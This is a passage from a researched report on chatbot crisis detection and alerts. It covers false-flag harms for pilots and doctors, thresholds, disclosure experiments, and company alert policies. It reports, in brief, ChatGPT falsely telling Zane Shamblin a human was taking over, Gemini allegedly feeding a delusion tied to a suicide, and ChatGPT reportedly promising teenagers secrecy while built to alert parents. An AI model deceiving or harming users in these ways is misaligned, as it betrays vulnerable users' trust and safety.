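A missed crisis can end in death, and if the person is a pilot or a surgeon, it may endanger others. The harm from a false flag depends mostly on who learns of it. If the chatbot asks a user who isn't in crisis about suicidal thoughts, the user may be annoyed or may stop mentioning bad nights. A friend who gets a mistaken alert may go on worrying after the user explains. A manager who gets one may give the next important project to someone else, and the user may never find out why.

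A false alarm could do far more harm if it reached a licensing body. A doctor might have to pay for an evaluation lasting several days and lose work in the meantime. A pilot who saw a doctor to clear up the mistake would have to list the visit on the next FAA medical form. There seem to be no published figures on how often a false alarm from software has led to a licensing investigation, or how those cases ended.

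Physician health programs already evaluate doctors after a single drunk-driving arrest, which is evidence about as weak as the ChatGPT detector's 12%. But arrests are rare and publicly recorded, while the detector would wrongly flag 1% of all doctors who are well every week.

Licensing bodies also need to know whether a person in crisis is impaired. Of the flags that survived human review, 72% would be right about the crisis, but if one in five people in crisis were unable to work safely, only about 14% would be for someone who is impaired. A flag that is right about the crisis can therefore still lead to an unjustified investigation.

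### Matching the threshold to the step

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the deployer does after a user is flagged. Let B be the benefit of taking a step when the user is in crisis, H the harm when the user is not, and p the probability that the flag is correct. The step does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently if p is greater than H ÷ (H + B).

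Nobody has measured B and H for a chatbot, so the ratios in this table are only illustrations.

| Step | Harm if needless, compared with benefit if needed | Lowest acceptable share correct | False flags tolerated per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gentle question in the chat | One-fiftieth | 2% | 50 |
| An alert to a contact the user chose | One-quarter | 20% | 4 |
| A call to someone the user did not choose | Equal | 50% | 1 |
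| A report to a licensing body | Nine times | 90% | About 0.1 |

With these ratios, the 12% detector would justify a gentle question but nothing further down the table. Flags that had passed human review, 72% of which were correct, would also justify both kinds of contact with another person, but not a report to a licensing body. B should include only the benefit a step adds beyond a milder one. If a user would accept help after a question, calling her sister adds little benefit but still carries the full harm of the call.

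Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, modeled two treatments for US patients flagged as being at high risk. Follow-up contact, mostly by phone or mail, cost $96 a year and reduced suicide attempts by 17%. It was worth the money if at least 0.8% of those flagged would otherwise attempt suicide, or about 124 false flags for each correct one. Cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. It was worth the money if at least 1.7% of those flagged would otherwise attempt suicide.

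Those thresholds are low because an attempt costs so much more than an unneeded phone call. Ross and colleagues counted money and patients' time but not damaged trust or a lost license, so their result supports offering people help on weak evidence, but not reporting them. With 95% specificity and 25% sensitivity, follow-up contact would lower the suicide rate among these patients by only about 3%, and therapy by only about 10%.

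An average can also hide large differences between flags. If 72% of reviewed flags are correct, those based on a stated plan may be right far more often, and those based on ambiguous remarks far less. A deployer should therefore apply the threshold to each case, which requires calibrated probabilities. If the software gives each person in a group a 20% chance of being in crisis, about 20% of them should be. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked calibration for only 9% of suicide prediction models.

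Asking the imaginary physician described earlier a gentle question would be justified even if only one in 50 people who made the same remarks were in crisis. Calling her hospital would need much stronger evidence, because it could damage her career even if the suspicion proved wrong.

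## Experiments on confiding, being asked and accepting help

A gentle question can help the imaginary physician only if she answers it honestly and then accepts help. Researchers have run experiments on each of these steps, but hardly any of their participants risked losing a professional license. The soldiers among them are closest to her situation, because what they admit on an official form can affect their careers.

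### Confiding in a machine

People often tell a computer things they would keep from an interviewer, especially about illegal or stigmatized behavior. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, tested whether one reason is that nobody seems to be watching. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked about topics such as sleep. They randomly assigned participants to be told either that software controlled her or that a colleague in another room was watching, listening and choosing her replies. Separately, they varied which was true.

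Participants who believed they were talking to software were less afraid of being judged and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person or software actually controlled the character made no difference to their fear or their effort to impress. One participant who thought people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The effect was modest. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and test result imply about half that. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the people they had recruited, including those who didn't believe what they had been told about the character, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. These measures also cover how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) says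 that another 2014 paper, led by Gale Lucas, found that people revealed more personal details when they thought the interviewer was automated.

If a company tells users that its staff may read alarming messages, users again have reason to think someone is observing them. In the experiment, the supposed observer was a stranger with no power over the participants. A pilot who imagines an observer who could report to the FAA would probably hold back more, though nobody has tested this.

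Lucas and colleagues then tried the virtual interviewer with people from the military. In their first study, National Guard members just back from a year in Afghanistan answered questions about three symptoms of PTSD on the official health form, on an anonymous form and in the interview. The second study included serving personnel and veterans and left out the official form.

| Average number of symptoms reported, out of three | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
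|---|---|---|---|
| 24 National Guard members | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 126 service members and veterans | Not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| The half of the 126 with milder symptoms | Not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| The half of the 126 with more severe symptoms | Not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The first study had few participants, and the interviewer's questions were broader than those on the forms. She asked about any bad dreams, while the forms asked about nightmares after a horrible experience. The second study used the same wording for both, and the difference shrank until it could have been due to chance (Lucas and colleagues report p = 0.08). It was clear only among people who had reported mild symptoms on a separate questionnaire. Some of them may have been hiding worse symptoms that came out in conversation. But they could only tick yes or no on the form, while two coders decided whether their spoken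 answers counted as a symptom, so the interview may also have picked up ordinary bad dreams.

Serving personnel reported far fewer symptoms than veterans, an average of 0.16 compared with 1.27, and the software interviewer did not narrow that gap. Veterans may have been more ill, but if part of the gap arose because serving personnel feared for their careers, talking to software did not remove that fear.

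Outside the laboratory, some people tell chatbots what doctors and pilots tend to hide. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analyzed chats donated by users and found that 18.0% of conversations with high self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts and 17.5% involved substance use. These figures cover only the most revealing conversations, so they don't show how many users confide such things.

### When an answer can lead to a referral

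The researchers promised the National Guard members that nobody would observe the interview and that the recordings would stay within the research team. A deployer that sends alerts can't promise users the same privacy. No published experiment appears to have told chatbot users that a message might trigger an alert and then measured what they wrote.

The nearest evidence comes from another National Guard sample. In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, Anestis and Green (2015) asked 789 members about current suicidal thoughts twice. The members knew that their answers to one measure could get them referred to on-site military mental health staff, who would not see their answers to the other. Of these members, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts on the measure that staff would not see, and 6.0%, about a third fewer, did so on the one that could lead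 to a referral.

The individual answers were less consistent than these totals suggest. About 46 people admitted suicidal thoughts only when no referral could follow, but about 18 admitted them only when one could. Some of the 18 may have wanted the referral. If they were answering carelessly, about as many of the 46 probably were too, which leaves roughly 28 people who held back because of the possible referral. The researchers also did not vary the order of the two measures, so some people may have changed their answers for other reasons.

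If ChatGPT users reacted as strongly, the first detector in the previous section would make about 1.03 million correct flags a week instead of 1.62 million. The number of false flags would hardly change, so the share of flags that are correct would fall from 12% to about 8%. The real drop may be smaller, because ordinary users have less to fear from an alert than soldiers do and many never read the terms that mention alerts, though it could be larger among pilots.

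An alert system can still be worth this loss. Of 1,000 Guard members, about 94 would confide in a system that could refer nobody, and about 60 would confide in one that could refer everyone who confided. Which system is better depends on how much referral helps those 60 and whether the other 34 would have benefited from confiding.

Users also care about what happens to their conversations afterward. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, identified nine kinds of privacy and security control across 87 chatbot apps. They then asked 354 US adults who regularly used chatbots for emotional support how each control would affect their willingness to confide. The option to delete conversations or a whole account increased willingness most. Technically stronger protections, such as processing everything on the user's own device,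 helped less because people found them hard to understand. Requiring a second proof of identity at login seemed protective but made people less willing to use the chatbot, because it got in the way when they were upset.

Many participants doubted that the controls would work as promised. None of the nine controls concerned alerts, and people were rating an imaginary chatbot, so the results only hint at how they would react to an alert. But if people value being able to take back what they wrote, an alert is particularly unwelcome, because it can't be taken back once a relative has read it.

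The same worry keeps people from confiding in professionals. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional. Life in Mind's summary reports that 39% had never told their clinician about the thoughts, most often because they feared the clinician would not keep them confidential. Some people are unsure what a clinician would do. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student at an out-of-state university was holding back from a counselor because they didn't know the local reporting laws. A clear explanation might have reassured this student, but not someone who understands the rules and has good reason to fear them.

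People with the most to disclose may also worry most about privacy. In a large US study of adolescents, described in NEJM Clinician, boys who had avoided health care over confidentiality concerns were more likely than other boys to be depressed or to have attempted suicide. Anxious pilots in the French survey showed a similar pattern.

The best figures on whether fear of the consequences draws people to AI come from Varadarajan and colleagues. About a fifth of their participants feared what might happen if they told a professional, but only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason for turning to AI. For 49.0%, the main reason concerned other people, such as not wanting to worry them or be judged by them. In YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, a 21-year-old student and mental health advocate says that chatbots appeal to people partly because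 they won't call the police, but this is her opinion and not a result of the survey of 1,340 young people that the article covers.

Many users would therefore still object to an alert even if it didn't go to the police. Someone who confides in software to avoid worrying her sister may object even more to an alert sent to her sister than to one sent to the police. A licensed professional may worry both about upsetting family and about being reported to a licensing board.

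### Whether asking about suicide does harm

A deployer might hesitate to ask about suicide for fear of putting the idea into someone's head. In 2005 the psychologist Madelyn Gould and her colleagues published a randomized trial that tested whether asking has that effect, with more than 2,300 students at six high schools in New York State. Half of the students took a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half took the same survey without them. Two days later, all of them answered questions about suicide.

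The students who had already answered the suicide questions were no more distressed than the others, and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. This was also true of students with depression, substance problems or a previous suicide attempt. Depressed students and those who had attempted suicide seemed slightly better off if they had been asked. Two meta-analyses published in 2018 pooled later studies, many of adults, and neither found that asking did harm overall. One found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts afterward.

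This is reassuring about asking the question, since there is no obvious reason why a surgeon would be more suggestible than a depressed teenager. But the trial does not show that answering is safe, because the students had no careers to lose by answering honestly. A pilot who says yes to an employer's assistant may create a record that disqualifies them from flying while taking antidepressants.

Asking can also lead people to disclose what they would not volunteer. In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, young people were most likely to tell health care providers about suicidal thoughts or self-injury when asked directly, although many still concealed them. Their greatest fear was that the provider would tell a parent. Those whose provider had done so without involving them first thought they were less likely to confide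 again. Providers may do this mainly in the worst cases, so the breach may not fully explain the reluctance. The finding is still a reason for deployers to involve the user before contacting anyone, whenever there is time.

### Getting people to use a referral

People who are given a helpline number often don't contact the helpline. Ajmani and colleagues collected accounts from 53 people who had talked to a chatbot in a crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One became frustrated by the repeated advice and eventually went to sleep. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis.

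These users still accepted some kinds of help. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. They had mostly turned to the chatbot to vent (44%) or get advice (19%) without being judged or becoming a burden. The researchers also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who recommended small steps toward another person, such as naming someone who might be supportive or practicing what to say.

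These accounts come from volunteers recruited through a mental health charity, who were mostly satisfied with the chatbot. Only two of the 53 reported a household income of $100,000 or more, so the accounts are weak evidence about surgeons or airline captains. The study also had no comparison group, and some volunteers might have sought care or called a friend anyway.

A randomized trial by Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock, published in 2019, tested a way to improve referrals to crisis services. The trial ran on Koko, which *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes as a nonprofit online peer-support platform. When software identified a post as a sign of crisis, all users received details of crisis services. The treatment group also got a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using the services and responded to their answer. Only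 about a fifth of users in crisis said they were very likely to use the referral. The most common objections were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

Several hours later, the researchers asked whether people had used a crisis service. The exchange increased use by 23%. If 20 of every 100 people would have contacted a service anyway, about 25 would with the exchange. The effect is worthwhile for something so easy to provide, but only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and nobody checked their answers against the services' records. The trial also didn't measure whether people recovered.

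No similar trial with a current AI model appears to exist. A modern chatbot could respond to a much wider range of objections than Koko's scripted exchange could. A pilot might object mainly that a call would end up on a medical form, and a surgeon that a hospital would find out. A useful answer would explain what the service records and who can see those records. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals* reports that text-based crisis services are usually anonymous, and that they typically call emergency services only when someone is in immediate danger and will not agree to a less intrusive safety plan. Many users may not know this. But if a chatbot wrongly promised confidentiality, a pilot who relied on that promise could lose their certificate.

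How people want to be referred to help depends on how much danger they are in. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

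The researchers also scored how much each participant preferred resources or a human over further conversation, from −3 to +3. The score averaged 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. On average, then, the people at highest risk had no clear preference for or against referrals. A company that tests its crisis messages on healthy volunteers would probably overestimate how welcome they are to people at risk.

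Who the user is referred to may also matter. In the same survey, people whose chatbot had more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional, although nearly everyone who received them approved of them. People with supportive friends may be more likely both to be told to contact someone they know and to do so, so an experiment is needed to test whether the suggestion itself makes a difference.

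For people in demanding jobs, the best contact may be someone who knows the job. *Suicide risk communication and intervention preferences for veterans and service members* found that 51.1% of respondents would confide suicidal thoughts to military friends, compared with 18.0% for other friends and 10.5% for general medical providers. These figures reflect what people said they would prefer, not what they did in a crisis. Pilots and doctors might similarly prefer a trained colleague from a peer support program to a helpline.

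A deployer can also offer help on the spot. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a randomized trial with 2,452 adolescents in which a 20- to 30-minute online exercise worked better than a comparison program. Such an exercise could suit a professional who will not see a therapist, because it need not create a medical record. It does not replace urgent care for a user who is suicidal or psychotic.

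### Following up after the first contact

Someone who accepts help once may not go on to get treatment, so some hospitals combine a safety plan with follow-up calls. The patient and a clinician write down the warning signs of a crisis, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make the home safer. After discharge, staff phone the patient until the patient starts treatment or no longer wants the calls.

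Barbara Stanley and her colleagues evaluated this combination in 2018 with 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. Over six months, about 3% of those who received the plan and the calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with about 5% of those who received usual care. The first group also had about twice the odds of attending mental health treatment. The study was not randomized. Five hospitals offered the program and four did not, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result. The study also cannot separate the effect of the calls from that of the plan.

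Brief caring messages require even less of the recipient. In a randomized trial that began in San Francisco in the 1960s, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom followed 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or a suicidal crisis and had then refused or abandoned further treatment. For five years, about half received short letters that expressed concern and made no demands. Fewer people in this group than in the other died by suicide in the first two years, but the difference then faded. Like professionals who avoid care, the participants had turned down treatment, but the hospital already knew about their illness.

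In a 2019 trial, Katherine Comtois and colleagues randomly assigned 658 US soldiers and Marines with suicidal thoughts to usual care alone or usual care plus 11 caring text messages over a year. The messages did not reduce either current suicidal thoughts or crises that led to a hospital stay or medical evacuation, the two main outcomes. About 9% of those who received the messages attempted suicide, compared with 15% of the others, but this was a secondary outcome and many participants did not complete the follow-up. The participants had careers to protect, but clinicians had already identified them, so the trial does not show whether messages help people who are still hiding a crisis.

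A chatbot could ask the physician a few days later how she is sleeping, without telling anyone else. No published trial appears to have tested whether this would help. The letters and texts came from people, and a message she knows is automated may mean less to her.

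## What AI companies and platforms do after an alert

Once software has flagged a user, the company can leave the next step to that user or bring in somebody else. Bringing in somebody else can reach a person who would never ask for help, but it also makes a mistake more harmful. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), written for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, compared what the largest companies were doing as of February 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that contacted the police about self-harm or passed users directly to a human helper. Since then, OpenAI has let adults name someone to alert, and Meta has begun alerting parents about teenagers' chats with its assistant.

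The table shows the procedures for suicide and self-harm that four companies have published.

| Product | What the user sees | Do staff review flagged chats? | Who else may hear | Emergency services or police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Helplines, and a warning before an adult's contact is alerted | Yes, before any alert | A contact the adult chose, or a linked teenager's parent | In August 2025, not for self-harm |
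| Claude (Anthropic) | A banner with helplines and a safety plan | No routine review described | Nobody described | None described |
| Gemini (Google) | A one-touch link to a helpline | None described | Nobody described | None described |
| Meta AI | Helplines | Yes, before any alert to a parent | A supervising parent | Planned for imminent suicide risk |

### Only the user

Anthropic and Google leave the decision to the user. On Claude.ai, a small AI model scans conversations and shows a banner with crisis resources, separately from Claude's reply. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the user can dismiss the banner for about two hours with no consequences for the account. The banner offers local helplines and a link to Koko, the nonprofit that hosted the referral experiment described earlier, where the user can write a safety plan in about five minutes. Koko doesn't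 require an account, and neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the conversation, so a pilot who fears leaving a record risks little by using them.

According to Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, the banner also appears when a user writes fiction centered on suicide or asks how to help someone else. Many of these users are not in crisis, but a person who writes about "a friend" and means herself gets the same resources without having to admit anything. Anthropic accepts some needless banners in order to miss fewer people, which is reasonable when a needless banner causes only a moment's annoyance.

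*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a similar design for Gemini. The user can call, text or chat with a helpline in one touch, and the option stays available for the rest of the conversation. No published test compares this with a banner that the user can dismiss. A lasting button may help someone who changes their mind later, but it may also irritate someone who has decided against calling.

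A suicide helpline suits some crises better than others. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that a father is suing Google because Gemini allegedly drew his adult son into a delusional relationship with an AI persona and contributed to his suicide. Someone with such a delusion may see no reason to press a helpline button. Google also trains Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, a safeguard that doesn't depend on users knowing they are ill.

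Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, introduced a helpline pop-up in 2024. Futurism reporters later told one of its characters plainly that they were harming themselves, but the pop-up did not appear and the conversation continued.

There is little evidence on whether these messages help. In December 2025, Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. Newer models have replaced it, and the tests graded the model's responses, not what users did next. Neither Anthropic nor Google has published how many people contact a helpline after seeing one. The Koko trial found that answering a user's objections increased the use of crisis services, but a banner cannot answer objections. The study of US veterans found less suicidal behavior after safety planning, but the planning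 involved a clinician and follow-up calls, so the study is weak evidence for a plan that someone writes alone in five minutes.

### A helpline

Showing a user a helpline number is different from connecting them to the helpline. Clinicians use the term "warm handoff" when one helper introduces a patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That study took place in a children's clinic with mental health staff on site. It was also correlational, so the families who received warm handoffs may have been more interested in treatment from the start.

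In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organizations and other groups. They considered the warm handoff a largely unsolved design problem. ChatGPT falsely told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over, and a real handoff might have helped him.

A working handoff might open a chat with a counselor inside the app and offer to pass on a summary that the user has read and approved. The user would not have to explain everything again to a stranger, but the summary would give the helpline a written record, which a doctor or pilot might not want. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists some users' preference to keep talking to the AI among the obstacles to an effective handoff. Other users avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will.

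The evidence that calling a crisis line helps is encouraging but not conclusive. Madelyn Gould and her colleagues studied 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines and reported in 2007 that they were less suicidal by the end of the call. Among those the researchers reached again weeks later, hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further. The study had no comparison group, and some callers would have felt better anyway, because people tend to call at their worst moment.

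Helplines would also need enough staff. An estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If one in 20 of them contacted a helpline, that would be 90,000 conversations a week. In April 2026, Google's charitable arm announced $30 million over three years for helplines around the world to expand.

### A person the user chose

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026. The launch announcement from OpenAI and the current help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

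1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature does nothing until they do.
2. Software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
3. If it finds one, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests how to begin.
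4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It mentions that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes nothing the user wrote.

OpenAI promises that nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact unless the user sees a warning. The warning makes the process more open than a silent alert and gives users a chance to tell the contact in their own words. It also gives someone hiding a crisis time to claim they were joking. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether doing so stops an alert already under review.

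The feature works only on personal accounts, and OpenAI's help page confirms that it is not available in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, the versions for companies, large organizations and universities. A doctor who names her sister as her contact on her own account therefore doesn't have this protection when she uses the hospital's account. OpenAI gives no reason for the exclusion, but leaving out these accounts avoids the risk that staff might suspect their employer of being involved in the alerts.

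Trusted Contact also covers only some kinds of psychological crisis. The launch announcement referred to self-harm, but the help page now refers to suicide, so it is unclear whether self-injury without suicidal intent still qualifies. Neither page mentions psychosis or mania. The imaginary physician's remark about not planning past spring would probably not trigger an alert either, because she never mentions suicide.

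#### Uptake and criticism

OpenAI has not published how many people have enrolled, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterward. In September 2026, a reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that neither she nor her editor, both ChatGPT users, had been told about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When the reporter asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. That suggestion may come too late, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation.

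Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that ideally OpenAI would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who had read Sophie Rottenberg's log, tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Earlier in the year, her organization had held focus groups with people in peer support for suicidal thoughts. The participants wanted almost exactly this feature, a way to name a person in advance while they were thinking clearly.

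But those people had already told somebody about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant to sign up. Many of them believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them.

#### What it can do for someone who conceals

An alert goes out only if the user has enrolled, a contact has accepted, and the user then writes something that both the software and the reviewers recognize. Suppose 10% of users in crisis had an accepted contact and half of those wrote something explicit. If the software flagged 90% of these users and reviewers confirmed 95% of those flagged, about 4% of users in crisis would have someone alerted. If 50% had an accepted contact, the figure would be about 21%. Real enrollment is unknown, and the people who enroll are probably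 more open than average, so the feature would reach fewer of those who conceal than these figures suggest.

Rottenberg wrote about her plan roughly three months before she died, which would have left plenty of time for an alert. But she wrote that she did not intend to tell anyone, so she would probably have had to name a contact before the crisis began. Shamblin wrote openly for more than four hours on his last night, so a review within an hour could have been fast enough if he had enrolled and his contact had been awake to see the message.

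A surgeon or pilot might do best to enroll during a good period, when naming a contact feels like filling in an emergency form. A contact who is a colleague understands the job, as a volunteer in an airline peer support program does. But a doctor alerted about another doctor may wonder whether she has to report it, a conflict that a friend outside the profession doesn't face.

No published study shows whether Trusted Contact gets people into care or prevents suicide attempts. OpenAI could partly test this with a simple experiment, inviting a random half of its users to enroll and later asking both halves whether they had talked to anyone or sought treatment. For now, the best support is indirect and concerns suggestions rather than alerts. It is the link described earlier between a chatbot suggesting a friend or relative and the user contacting someone.

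### A person someone else chose

Teenagers usually don't choose who receives alerts about them. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's cannot read the conversations, but they may get an email, text and push notification if software and reviewers detect possible acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI accepted at launch that some alerts would be false, because it thought warning a parent was better than staying silent.

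The alerts may be much rarer than parents expect. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives further results from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, whose tests of new accounts produced no alerts. In the main test, psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource. Parents received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, and neither was repeated as sensitive conversations continued. That is very few, although two out of 251 is not a fair measure of sensitivity, because one alert can cover many messages and some messages call for a helpline number but not for contacting a parent.

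OpenAI disputes the findings. It says that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking accounts can take several hours because it checks that the adult is the parent. Once the accounts are linked, it aims to notify parents within an hour. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and produced no alert. One of its directors also said that ChatGPT assures teenagers it will not tell anyone about their conversations. If so, ChatGPT promises secrecy even though it is designed to tell someone in an emergency, and users who later find out may not confide again.

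Since July 2026, Meta has alerted parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when a teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). Staff check every flagged chat first, but the threshold is low, and parents are alerted even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alerts started in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. In February, Instagram had already announced alerts for repeated searches about suicide or self-harm, also only for parents enrolled in supervision (Ortutay, 2026). Meta has published no count of these alerts and no results.

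Character.AI instead introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). These sent parents a weekly summary of how long their child had used the app and which characters they had talked to, but the summary was not a crisis alert. That October, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This removes the riskiest product for minors without requiring the company to detect who is in trouble.

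#### Samaritans Radar

The clearest failure of this kind of design involved adults. In October 2014 the Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched Radar, a free tool for Twitter users. It scanned the public posts of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber when it found a phrase associated with distress. The people who wrote the posts did not know that anyone had signed up to monitor them.

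The Samaritans argued that the posts were public and that friends might otherwise miss them. Critics, including people with mental health problems, answered that a bully or a former partner could use Radar to learn when someone was most vulnerable. Some said they would stop posting about their mental health. The charity suspended Radar after nine days, too soon to show whether any alert had helped, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

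Radar and OpenAI's Trusted Contact send almost the same message to a friend. With Radar, anyone who followed a person could appoint themselves as that friend, while Trusted Contact users pick one contact and can remove them.

#### School monitoring software

Many US schools pay companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. When the software finds signs of self-harm or violence, it alerts school staff, and in some districts the police may follow up, especially at night. Like an employer that runs an AI assistant, a school owns the account, decides who reads the alerts and has power over the person who wrote the message.

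The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. About a third of the flags raised a genuine concern, which is higher than the 12% calculated earlier for a detector on ChatGPT. But the flags covered other dangers as well as suicide, and nobody knows how many students in trouble the software missed.

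In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations of students, according to the same report. Some of those students may have been in danger, and the figures do not show how many benefited. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed teachers in 2022 and found that 44% knew of a student at their school whom the police had contacted because of monitoring software. LGBTQ students reported that the software had revealed their sexuality or gender identity to adults.

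Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report on the software. Staff believed that alerts had identified suicidal students nobody would otherwise have noticed. That is plausible, since students often hide such thoughts from adults, but the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software was or whether it prevented harm. Staff remember the students they reached but have no record of what students write once they learn to use a private phone instead.

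### Emergency services and police

Facebook has the longest experience of sending help to users who did not ask for it. In November 2017, after testing in the US, it announced that it would use software to look for suicidal posts and live videos in most countries outside the European Union. Trained reviewers decided whether to show the user resources or call local emergency services. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, wrote that the new detection had led to more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. A year later, the company said it had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people.

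Meta still runs the system, which has grown. It made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, about 52 a day. This figure covers Instagram as well as Facebook and may include posts that other users reported, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier total. Meta is now building a way to refer adults and teenagers to emergency services when their conversations with Meta AI suggest an imminent risk of suicide. People who see a public post might call for help, but a user may write to a chatbot because they expect nobody else to read it.

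After nine years, nobody outside Meta can judge whether these checks save lives. The company counts referrals, but it has not published how many of the people were in danger, how many went to the hospital, or whether anyone was hurt when the police arrived. Individual cases are hard to interpret. The New York Times reported in 2018 that police in Ohio had visited a woman after a call from Facebook. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but an officer insisted on a hospital evaluation and drove her there. The call may have been a false alarm that took up her evening and invaded her privacy, or it may have been correct, since people at high risk often deny such thoughts.

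A welfare check can do harm even when the alarm is correct. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that emergency intervention is often fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. A doctor may also worry that police will take her to the emergency department where she works.

OpenAI has treated danger to the user differently from danger to others. In August 2025 it stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It was later considering when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. If reviewers investigate and find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. The user need not have named a target, method or time, because OpenAI wants its criteria to be flexible.

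Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm does not mention the police, but it refers to internal procedures for concerns raised outside its automated detection, including reports from third parties. A worried parent like Shamblin's could therefore report a concern, though Anthropic says only that it would assess how specific and imminent the danger is.

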